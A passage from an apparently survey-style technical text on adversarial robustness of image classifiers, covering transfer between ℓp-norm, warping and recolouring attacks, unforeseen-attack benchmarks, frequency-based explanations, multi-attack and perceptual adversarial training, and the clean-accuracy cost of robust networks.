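This is unsurprising because the MNIST ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4, more than four times the ℓ2 budget of 2. Training on ℓ2 attacks therefore seems to protect well against ℓ∞ attacks only when the budgets are of comparable size. In the opposite direction, the ℓ∞-trained network's threshold filters gave it almost no real protection against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks.

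Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave little protection against rotations on MNIST or CIFAR-10. When the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ changes and rotations, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy was 0.2% on MNIST and 8.7% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is barely above the standard network's 5.9% under rotation alone. Networks trained on rotations had 0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

### Attacks that are equally visible

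Comparisons like these depend on arbitrary choices of budget. A model might score low under ℓ2 attacks only because the researchers gave those attacks a larger budget. Laidlaw and colleagues reduced this problem by testing how visible the attacks were to people. Each participant saw an ImageNet photograph and an attacked copy for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and judged whether they were the same. The group used about 14,000 such judgements to choose budgets at which different attacks were about equally noticeable.

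They then trained and tested networks on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The JPEG attack in the table alters the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store an image, so its changes spread over small blocks of pixels.

| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
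| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| JPEG | 84.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% | 0.1% |
| Warping | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |

Training on ℓ2 changes transferred best by a wide margin. It protected against ℓ∞ and JPEG attacks, helped against recolouring, and partly protected against warping, where the ℓ2-trained network had about a third of the accuracy of the network trained on warping. It also reduced clean accuracy the most, by almost 14 percentage points. The ℓ∞-trained network had little protection against anything except ℓ∞ attacks and recolouring.

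Recolouring applies the same shift wherever a colour appears, so it tends to change many pixels by modest amounts, as ℓ∞ attacks do. That probably explains why training on ℓ∞ attacks helps against it. But training on recolouring gives almost no protection against ℓ∞ attacks, presumably because an ℓ∞ attacker can change each pixel independently, while recolouring covers only a tiny share of those changes.

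Equally visible attacks can differ in strength. Laidlaw and colleagues found that ℓ2 changes were the most damaging of the five kinds relative to their visibility, which lowers every figure in the ℓ2 column. Even the ℓ2-trained network scored higher under JPEG attacks than under ℓ2 attacks. But under ℓ2 attacks the ℓ∞-trained network scored 3.7%, far below the ℓ2-trained network's 41.0%, so most of the gap comes from training.

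A network can also resist two attacks separately but lose accuracy when the attacker can choose between them for each image. On ImageNet-100, ℓ2 and warping attacks succeeded on partly different images. The ℓ2-trained network had at least 22.8% accuracy under each of the five attacks, but 12.3% when the attacker used the most effective of the five on each image. An attack limited by a learned measure of visual similarity, rather than by any of the five budgets, reduced every network in the table to 0.5% accuracy or less.

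### What happens as the training budget grows

Kang and colleagues found that training with a larger ℓ∞ budget, which exposes the network to stronger changes, helps against other attacks only up to a point. In the 2019 version of their paper, they adversarially trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10 against eight attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which lays striped patterns over the image. In each test, the attacker tried to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

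Raw accuracies are hard to average across such different attacks, so Kang and colleagues defined a score called UAR, for unforeseen attack robustness. For a network M and an attack A with six budgets ε₁ to ε₆,

UAR(A, M) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack. ATA is the accuracy of a network trained on that same attack at that budget, so it indicates how much robustness one could reasonably expect. If M's Acc values at the six budgets are 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and the ATA values are 80, 75, 70, 65, 60 and 50%, the sums are 210 and 400, and the UAR is 100 × 210/400 = 52.5. The mUAR is the mean UAR over six attacks, leaving out ℓ∞ and ℓ2, so it measures robustness to unseen attacks for networks trained on either of those two norms.

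The table gives the ImageNet-100 results.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unseen-attack score (mUAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
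| ℓ2, 1200/255 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, 4800/255 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 lifted the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but cut the unseen-attack score from 42.3 to 31.8. The score under ℓ2 attacks fell even more. Someone who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would conclude that the larger budget had made the network more robust. Kang and colleagues suggest that at large budgets, fitting ℓ∞ changes makes the network less robust to all other changes.

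Clean accuracy fell from 83.9% to 70.8% over the same range, which could by itself lower the scores under other attacks. However, the ℓ2-trained networks provide evidence against this being the main cause. Doubling their budget from 2400/255 to 4800/255 lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points but left the unseen-attack score almost unchanged.

A good deal of protection also carries over to unseen attacks. The standard network had an unseen-attack score of 14.0. Even the worst adversarially trained network in the table more than doubled that, and the best ℓ∞-trained network tripled it. Small budgets gave particularly large gains relative to the clean accuracy lost. Training at 1/255 raised the score to 30.7 and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point.

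The protection is still well short of what training on the attack used in the test can achieve. The best networks for each attack had UAR scores above 80, and often above 90. The best ℓ2-trained network scored about halfway between the standard network and those networks, and it did better than the standard network under every attack except fog.

Kang and colleagues also tested defences that train without adversarial examples. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised the unseen-attack score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved clean accuracy. ℓ∞ training gives more robustness even at 1/255, although the comparison is rough because the ResNet-50 was trained on all thousand ImageNet classes.

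### The expanded benchmark

In 2023 the group rewrote the paper, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, and expanded the test to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, whose changes to the picture are not limited by a norm. Each attack has hidden settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, and uses PGD to find the settings that raise the network's loss most. A limit on the settings keeps the picture recognizable, which Kang and colleagues checked in a human study.

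The benchmark's main score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight of the attacks at medium strength. Defenders are not allowed to train on any of the eight. The table gives results for three ResNet-50 networks on the full ImageNet.

| Test | Standard | ℓ∞-trained, 8/255 | ℓ2-trained, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic warping | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
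| Wood (overlaid rings) | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch (colour shifts in horizontal bars) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope (overlaid coloured polygons) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixelation | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| UA2 (average of the eight attacks) | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

The ℓ2-trained network again has the better average, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the JPEG attack. On the other seven attacks, the two adversarially trained networks are about equal. Both gained noticeably against wood, glitch and snow, and almost nothing against Gabor noise and kaleidoscope. Those last two cover parts of the image with strong patterns, so they are the attacks in this benchmark most like a patch.

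Here, UA2 rose steadily from 6.4% to 10.0% as the ℓ∞ training budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255, without the earlier reversal. The two results are compatible because the clear decline on ImageNet-100 began only above 8/255.

Some networks did well without adversarial training. DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, had a UA2 of 27.7%, while a smaller transformer adversarially trained on ℓ∞ attacks had 25.8%. ConvNeXt-V2-large had 19.2%, even though an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero.

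The networks were strong against different attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large kept 39.1% accuracy under elastic warping and none under the JPEG attack, while an ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt-base kept 23.8% and 39.0%, respectively. So a network can average well on this benchmark without resisting norm-limited attacks. But the modern networks were larger or had more training data than the ResNet-50s, and Kang and colleagues found that scale, data augmentation and pretraining all help. Across all the networks they tested, robustness to norm-limited attacks correlated with robustness to unseen attacks.

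More varied data also helps adversarially trained networks. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, an ℓ∞-trained network had a UA2 of 41.5%. A network with the same architecture, trained with 50 million generated images, reached 51.5%, though it also used a smaller training budget. Adding PixMix, which blends training photographs with complex patterns, raised the UA2 of an ℓ∞-trained network from 37.3% to 45.1% and its clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. Unlike a larger ℓ∞ budget, these changes improved both clean accuracy and robustness to unseen attacks.

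Talluri cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 comparison of sixteen networks under nine attacks at twenty strengths each, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. A single overwhelming attack is enough to determine the worst case, so this result gives little idea of how the networks would do against weaker attacks.

### Natural corruptions

Weather, blur and sensor noise can corrupt images without any attacker. Kang and colleagues found that robustness to such corruptions correlates with robustness to the random versions of their attacks. The optimized versions behave more like norm-limited attacks. Robustness to corruptions should therefore be tested separately, and adversarial training can both improve and reduce it.

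Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tried to explain the pattern. They started from earlier results on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with corruptions at five levels of severity. Adversarial training improved accuracy under every kind of noise and many kinds of blur but reduced it under fog and low contrast. At the lowest contrast, a standard network was 85.66% accurate and an adversarially trained one was 55.29% accurate. ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

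#### The frequency explanation

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Random noise has much more high-frequency content than a natural photograph, and blur removes fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues proposed that adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, so it becomes more robust to corruptions that affect fine detail and less robust to those that affect gradual changes.

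In one experiment, researchers added a single wave pattern to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and repeated the test for every frequency. The standard network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far more robust than the standard network at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest. With random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

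They also filtered high frequencies out of every image before passing it to a network. Without any adversarial training, this network did better under noise and blur and worse under fog and low contrast. This is good evidence that a preference for low frequencies can cause the pattern by itself. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that another adversarially trained network also became more robust to high-frequency changes, but less robust to low-frequency changes and less accurate on clean images.

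Training may have this effect because a network can learn to resist attacks by ignoring fine detail. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial changes to a standard network's inputs are mostly high-frequency. After adversarial training, the attacks that still work contain more low-frequency change.

A simpler cause may contribute to the weakness to reduced contrast. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can darken the lighter side of an edge and lighten the darker side, which erases any difference of up to 16/255, or 0.063. Training therefore discourages a network from relying on faint differences. If an object differs from its background by 0.3 and the contrast drops to a fifth, the difference shrinks to 0.06, and the network may ignore an edge it needs.

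#### Where the explanation fails

Training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption does not always protect a network against that corruption. Yin and colleagues added random low-frequency noise to the training images, matching the average strength of fog at every frequency. The resulting network was more robust to low-frequency waves but did worse than the standard network in fog at every severity. In the heaviest fog, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the standard network.

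Fog and the matching noise have the same average spectrum but look very different. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, and *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the failure to the noise destroying the image's statistics. A network that learns to ignore low-frequency noise may also learn to ignore much of the image.

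## Experiments in training against several attacks at once

Training a network on one attack leaves it exposed to others, so an obvious remedy is to train on several. This *joint training* works fairly well against the attacks it includes, though the network usually resists each of them somewhat less than a network trained on that attack alone. It adds little protection against attacks not used in training. Training on a much broader set of changes works better against those attacks, as does penalizing networks whose outputs vary a lot under attack.

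### Two ways to combine attacks

Tramèr and Boneh tried two strategies. Both start by running every attack separately on each training image, which gives one altered copy per attack. The *max* strategy updates the parameters using only the copy with the highest loss, while the *average* strategy uses all the copies with equal weight. If an image has a loss of 2.0 after an ℓ∞ attack and 0.4 after an ℓ1 attack, the max strategy uses only the ℓ∞ copy, and the average strategy updates the parameters to reduce the mean loss of 1.2.

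The max strategy suits defense against an attacker who picks the most effective attack for each image. It is meant to raise *union accuracy*, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack on the list. The average strategy is meant to raise the mean of the accuracies under each attack.

Each attack needs its own run of PGD, so the computation spent on generating attacks grows in proportion to their number. With seven-step PGD, training against one attack takes eight gradients per image. Under the max strategy, two attacks take 15 and twenty-one attacks take 148. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that a shortcut would be hard to find for perturbation sets that barely overlap, such as ℓ∞ and ℓ1.

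### A sparse step for ℓ1

Joint training needs a fast attack in every norm, and plain PGD is slow in ℓ1. At each step, PGD makes the change that raises the loss fastest for its size. In ℓ∞ that change moves every pixel value, but in ℓ1 it moves only the value whose gradient entry is largest in magnitude. If the gradient is (3, −4, 1) and the step size is 0.1, putting the whole step into the second value raises the loss by about 0.4, while splitting it evenly between the first two raises it by about 0.35. Changing a single value is the best choice for one tiny step, but ten such steps can alter at most ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

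Tramèr and Boneh's attack, SLIDE, changes a set fraction of the input values at each step, choosing those with the largest gradient entries. When the fraction is 1%, each step changes about 31 values by equal amounts, and a projection then brings the total change back within the ℓ1 budget. The attack skips any value already at 0 or 1 that the step would push out of range. It was about as strong as a much slower optimization attack.

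### Joint training compared with specialists

The table gives union accuracies from Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, with the same budgets as in the cross-attack tests. "Rotation" includes small shifts. The ceiling is the lower of the two accuracies that specialist networks reached, each under the attack it was trained against. A joint network would reach the ceiling if it matched the less accurate specialist under that specialist's attack and also resisted the other attack on every image it got right.

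| Dataset and attacks | Best network trained on one attack | Average strategy | Max strategy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ or rotation | 8.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ or rotation | 0.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% |

Joint training helped most where networks trained against a single attack had failed. Against ℓ∞ changes and rotations on CIFAR-10, it raised union accuracy from 8.7% to 65.7%. Its union accuracy was about five percentage points below the ceiling on CIFAR-10 and almost eight below on MNIST. Joint training against three norms on MNIST did much worse, partly because the networks learned to mask their gradients.

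The joint ℓ∞ and ℓ1 network had a mean accuracy of 64.1% under the two attacks and a union accuracy of 61.1%, so only about 6% of test images were classified correctly under one attack but not the other. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are simply easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack. Their joint CIFAR-10 networks also reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so part of the shortfall may come from too little data, as with single attacks.

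Kang and colleagues got worse results with the max strategy on ImageNet-100. The table gives their UAR scores, where a score of 100 means the network is as robust as networks trained on the attack in question. The ℓ1 and warping budgets are the same with and without ℓ∞ training.

| Training | ℓ∞ score | Score on the other attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 alone | 59 | 87 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 44 | 62 |
| Warping alone | 36 | 81 |
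| Warping and ℓ∞ | 35 | 65 |

In both cases, adding ℓ∞ attacks to the training lowered the ℓ∞ score as well as the other score. The joint training must have missed a better solution that the same architecture could represent, because the network trained without ℓ∞ attacks scored higher on both. A conflict between the two kinds of robustness cannot explain why both scores fell.

### Attacks that mix two kinds of change

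Union accuracy only covers attackers who use one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker split the budget between kinds of change. For a share β between 0 and 1, the attacker rotates the image by up to 30β degrees, shifts it by up to 3β pixels, and then runs an ℓ∞ attack with the remaining fraction, 1 − β, of the usual budget. The attacker tries many random combinations and keeps the one that is worst for the model.

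This lowered the jointly trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, although the network had trained on both types of change at full strength. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 changes lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

A linear model shows why an attacker gains little by mixing two norms. If the full ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by 0.6 and the full ℓ1 attack by 0.4, an even mixture lowers it by 0.5, less than the ℓ∞ attack alone. In Tramèr and Boneh's mathematical model of rotation, by contrast, the attacker can move the most informative pixel to whichever of several positions is worst for the classifier. The worst of half as many positions is usually almost as bad, so the attacker can halve the rotation with little loss and use the other half of the budget for ℓ∞ changes.

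### Later methods

#### Combining the attacks at every step

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter argue that the max and average strategies often settle on a poor compromise, because each attack searches its own set and ignores the others. Their *multi steepest descent* builds a single alteration instead. At each step, the program does the following:

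1. Compute the gradient at the current altered image.
2. From that image, take one step suited to each norm, and project each result onto that norm's own set.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and start the next step from it.

The search can therefore begin with an ℓ∞ step and continue with an ℓ1 step. All the candidates use the same gradient, so each extra norm adds only one forward pass per step to compare losses.

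On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1, union accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the better of the simple strategies. On MNIST it was 58.4%, compared with at most 42.1% for earlier methods. However, Tramèr and Boneh reported 52.4% at the same MNIST budgets for their own networks trained with the max or average strategy, so the true gain on MNIST may be closer to 6 percentage points than 16.

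#### Choosing one attack at a time

Training can also use a single attack per minibatch, so that the computation does not grow with the number of attacks. Croce and Hein's 2022 method, E-AT, briefly fine-tunes a network that is already robust to attacks in one norm, and more often picks the attacks against which it is least robust. In *TaFD*, a paper on a rival defence, Xie, He and Fang (2026) note that E-AT also uses a geometric relation between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

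In a linear model, the Euclidean length of the weights is at most the square root of the product of two quantities, the sum of the absolute weights and the largest absolute weight. So if neither an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 nor an ℓ1 budget of 12 can change the model's answer, no ℓ2 perturbation of size up to √(12 × 8/255), or 0.61, can change it either. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks would then cover the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 without training on ℓ2 attacks.

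Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, treat the choice of which attack to train on as a *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. An attack receives a reward if training on it has recently lowered the loss under that attack and under other attacks. It also receives a bonus, which is larger for attacks chosen less often. After 100 choices, the bonus is 2.15 for an attack chosen twice and 0.68 for one chosen twenty times.

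An ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network was fine-tuned for ten epochs on 21 attacks, three of them norm-bounded and 18 of other kinds, such as snow, blur and warping. The overall figure gives half the weight to the three norm-bounded attacks. Times are averages over three datasets.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Three norms | 18 other attacks | Overall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.9% | 31.1% | 35.9% | 33.5% | |
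| Random choice | 84.6% | 53.8% | 49.0% | 51.4% | 2,387 s |
| E-AT | 83.6% | 52.9% | 50.1% | 51.5% | 2,391 s |
| Bandit | 85.3% | 52.9% | 50.7% | 51.8% | 2,408 s |
| Average strategy | 84.6% | 53.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% | 47,241 s |
| Average, with conflicting gradients adjusted | 84.4% | 53.8% | 50.4% | 52.1% | 47,824 s |

Running one attack at a time took about a twentieth of the time and lost almost nothing. The method of choosing the attack made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the overall figures for random choice, E-AT and the bandit differ by about as much as repeated runs of one method. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the bandit had a clearer lead over random choice, at 57.8% to 55.9%. All these figures are averages, so the share of images classified correctly under all 21 attacks could be much lower.

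Choosing attacks at random doesn't always work well. When Laidlaw and colleagues did this with four attacks on CIFAR-10, union accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 21.4% for the max strategy, and mean accuracy over the four attacks was also low. Wang and colleagues started from a network that was already robust, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

#### Separating attacks by frequency

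Xie and colleagues argue that defending against some attacks requires separate parts of the network. Norm-limited attacks mostly alter fine detail, while colour attacks change the colour of large areas together. The loss must stay sensitive to whatever distinguishes the classes, so making it insensitive to colour concentrates that sensitivity in the remaining directions.

Suppose the useful direction is (0.6, 0.8), where the first coordinate is colour, and the gradient must have a component of at least 1 along it. The shortest such gradient is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1. The shortest that ignores colour is (0, 1.25), with length 1.25, so an ℓ2 attack of the same size does 25% more damage.

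The TaFD network groups the training attacks by the frequencies they alter. A small classifier predicts the group for each image, and the network sends the image through filters and layers reserved for that group. Its mean accuracy on CIFAR-100 under two norm-limited and five colour attacks was 31.9%, compared with 25.6% for the average strategy. Most of the gain came from the separate layers, since a version without frequency processing still reached 29.4%.

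TaFD kept only 13.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while a network trained on that attack alone kept 25.5%. Xie and colleagues also tested attacks designed to send an image to the wrong layers. These often fooled the group classifier but were no more effective overall. For the norm-limited tests, they used APGD alone, without the gradient-free part of AutoAttack. This omission matters because the network's routing has no usable gradient of its own. They tested only attack types that had been used in training.

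### Adding attacks over time

Defenders rarely know every attack at the start, so they may want to train on new ones as they appear. Wang and colleagues tried the simplest version of this, fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network on one attack after another for three epochs each. Robustness fell when summed over all pairs of training and test attacks. Training on most of the weather, blur and pattern attacks weakened resistance to norm-limited attacks, and training on pixelation even lowered accuracy under pixelation.

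They attribute this *catastrophic forgetting* to the parameters moving too far from values that suited the earlier attacks. For two attacks, they derive a limit on how far the parameters can move before the average loss may rise:

‖Δθ‖ < 2 ‖∇R‖ cos ψ / λ

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, R is the average worst-case loss over both attacks, and λ measures how sharply R curves. The angle ψ lies between the gradient of R and the gradient for the new attack alone. If ‖∇R‖ is 1, ψ is 60 degrees and λ is 10, the limit is 0.1. The safe change shrinks as the two attacks pull the parameters in more different directions, and it reaches zero when ψ is 90 degrees.

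Frequently returning to the old attacks prevents most of the forgetting. Cycling through all 21 attacks in a fixed order gave an overall accuracy of 51.2% on CIFAR-10, close to that of the other methods. A defender who adds an attack therefore has to keep training on the earlier ones.

### Attacks outside the list

Kang and colleagues used their unseen-attack score to test whether joint training also helps against attacks not used in training. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to ℓ2 training doubled the computation and raised the best score only from 50.7 to 50.9. At each ℓ2 budget, the gain was between 0.1 and 1.0 points.

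This pair of attacks is a weak test of whether training on varied attacks helps, since ℓ2 training already gave most of the available ℓ∞ robustness. Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks against a more varied set of attacks, consisting of ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring. They then tested the networks on two attacks limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. Under the weaker attack, the average strategy had 10.6% accuracy and ℓ2 training alone had 6.3%. Under the stronger, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%.

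Wang and colleagues added their 18 other attacks to the training three at a time and measured accuracy on every group after each addition. Accuracy on two of the groups clearly improved once they were included in training. Adding edge, fog and texture attacks slightly lowered accuracy on another group that had not yet been added. Joint training is thus a reasonable defence against attacks the defender can identify in advance, but it helps little, if at all, against others.

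### Training on a perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the list with one much broader set, all the changes that leave an image looking nearly the same. People cannot judge every image during training, so a network has to stand in for them. The distance they used, LPIPS, compares two images as follows:

1. Run both images through an image classifier and record the values in its layers.
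2. At each position in each layer, scale the values across channels to a Euclidean length of 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join all the values into one long list φ(x) for each image, and take the Euclidean distance between the lists, d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

If two channels have the values (3, 4) at some position, step 2 turns them into (0.6, 0.8). If an altered image has (6, 8) there, step 2 gives the same result, so that position adds nothing to the distance. If it has (4, 3), the result is (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.28 away from (0.6, 0.8).

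In the visibility study described earlier, each attack's average distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. Warped, recoloured and noisy images that people found about equally noticeable had similar distances by this measure, so one moderate limit can cover all of them. Their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances varied widely.

The set has a complicated shape, so projecting onto it is difficult. The main attack, LPA, uses a penalty instead and maximizes

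(highest wrong-class score − correct-class score) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero within the limit ε and grows with the distance beyond it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a damaging image inside the limit. *Perceptual adversarial training* uses a faster version of the attack that skips the search over λ but sometimes exceeds the limit. The distance can be computed with the network being trained or with a fixed one, such as AlexNet, an early image classifier.

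The CIFAR-10 results below compare this with joint training on the first four attacks.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring | Any of the four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, average | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint, max | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
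| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training matched or beat joint training on union accuracy without using any of the four attacks, and took about a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version was more accurate against warping than a network trained on warping, which had 53.9%, so training on an attack evidently doesn't always give the highest accuracy against it. On ImageNet-100, perceptual training reached 32.5% against any of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training, with clean accuracy about three points lower.

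The method remains weak even against the set of image changes it trains on. LPA left the ImageNet-100 network with 2.4% accuracy. The set does not include visible changes such as adversarial patches.

### A formal account of unforeseen attacks

Whether the four attacks in the table were unseen depends on the definition. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the perceptual set contains a large part of them. They call an attacker *foreseen* if every change the attacker can make lies in S, the set of changes used in training. An *unforeseen* attacker has a larger set, T, that contains all of S. By this definition, joint training makes some unforeseen attackers foreseen but gives no guarantee against the rest.

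For an unforeseen attacker, the worst-case loss over T is at least as high as over S. Dai and colleagues bound the difference using *variation*, the largest distance between a network's outputs for any two allowed versions of the same image, averaged over images:

loss over T − loss over S ≤ c × V(T)

V(T) is the variation over T, and c limits how fast the loss can change with the output. The defender cannot measure V(T) without knowing T, so the argument needs an *expansion function*, a rule that bounds V(T) given V(S). For the linear model with weights (1, −2, 0.5), an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the score vary by 0.7 in total and a budget of 0.2 by 1.4, so the expansion function here doubles V(S). If S contains only the unaltered image, V(S) is zero whatever the value of V(T), so no such function exists in general.

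Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists between norms for linear models, provided the models do not respond vastly more strongly in some directions than in others. They did not prove this for neural networks, but they tested 315 saved copies of CIFAR-10 networks for each of two training norms. In these copies, the variation over T stayed below a linear function of the variation over S with a fairly gentle slope. This is encouraging for the norms they measured, but it does not cover rotation or fog.

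The bound is a reason to add V(S) to the training loss as a penalty. With ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 4.4% to 18.6% when the attacker could use either ℓ∞ changes or warping. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone rose slightly, from 47.5% to 48.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. When the attacker could also make ℓ2 changes of up to 1, accuracy fell slightly, from 24.9% to 24.4%.

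The penalty worked better with perceptual training. At the smaller of two training limits, it raised union accuracy over the four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% and accuracy under LPA from 2.2% to 29.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Part of the gain was a trade between attacks, since accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes fell by about seven points each. At the larger limit, union accuracy was already 27.8% without the penalty, which raised it by only one point.

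## Surveys of published models: the cost in clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually misclassify more clean images than standard networks do. Papers seldom report how many more, because they tend to compare each new robust network with earlier robust ones. *VanillaBench*, by Bunzel, compares the clean accuracy of 186 networks from RobustBench with that of standard networks. In its most reliable figures, the average loss is between 4 and 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the norm. Other studies show that the loss is mainly in classes that standard networks already misclassify more often.

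### The gap and its references

VanillaBench defines the gap as

Δ = clean accuracy of the robust network − clean accuracy of a standard reference

A negative gap means that the robust network is less accurate. Most of the references come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. Bunzel used the accuracy of the best standard model there, the median accuracy, and the median of the top ten, each with and without models that had extra training data. Two more references are the best standard model published up to the robust network's year and a standard network of the same or a similar architecture.

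The measured drop in clean accuracy depends heavily on which standard model is used for comparison. The ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues trained on ImageNet with single-step attacks has a clean accuracy of 55.6%. That is 35.4 points below the best standard model, 27.0 below the median and 20.5 below a standard ResNet-50. The best model also differs in size, architecture and training data, so the 35.4-point gap is weak evidence of the effect of adversarial training. The gap may still matter to someone choosing a model to deploy, who could use the best standard model instead.

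The table gives average results for each of the four settings. An exact match is a standard network of precisely the same architecture.

| Setting | Networks | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Gap, matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to median model | Gap to best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 networks) | −11.4 | −12.0 |
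| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 networks) | −7.1 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 networks) | −24.3 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 networks) | −9.5 | −17.9 |

Bunzel attributes the small gap for ℓ2 to its weaker budget. The ten most robust networks in each setting also lose accuracy, though less than the average network. VanillaBench does not give architecture-matched gaps for them, so the next table compares them with standard models listed as using no extra data.

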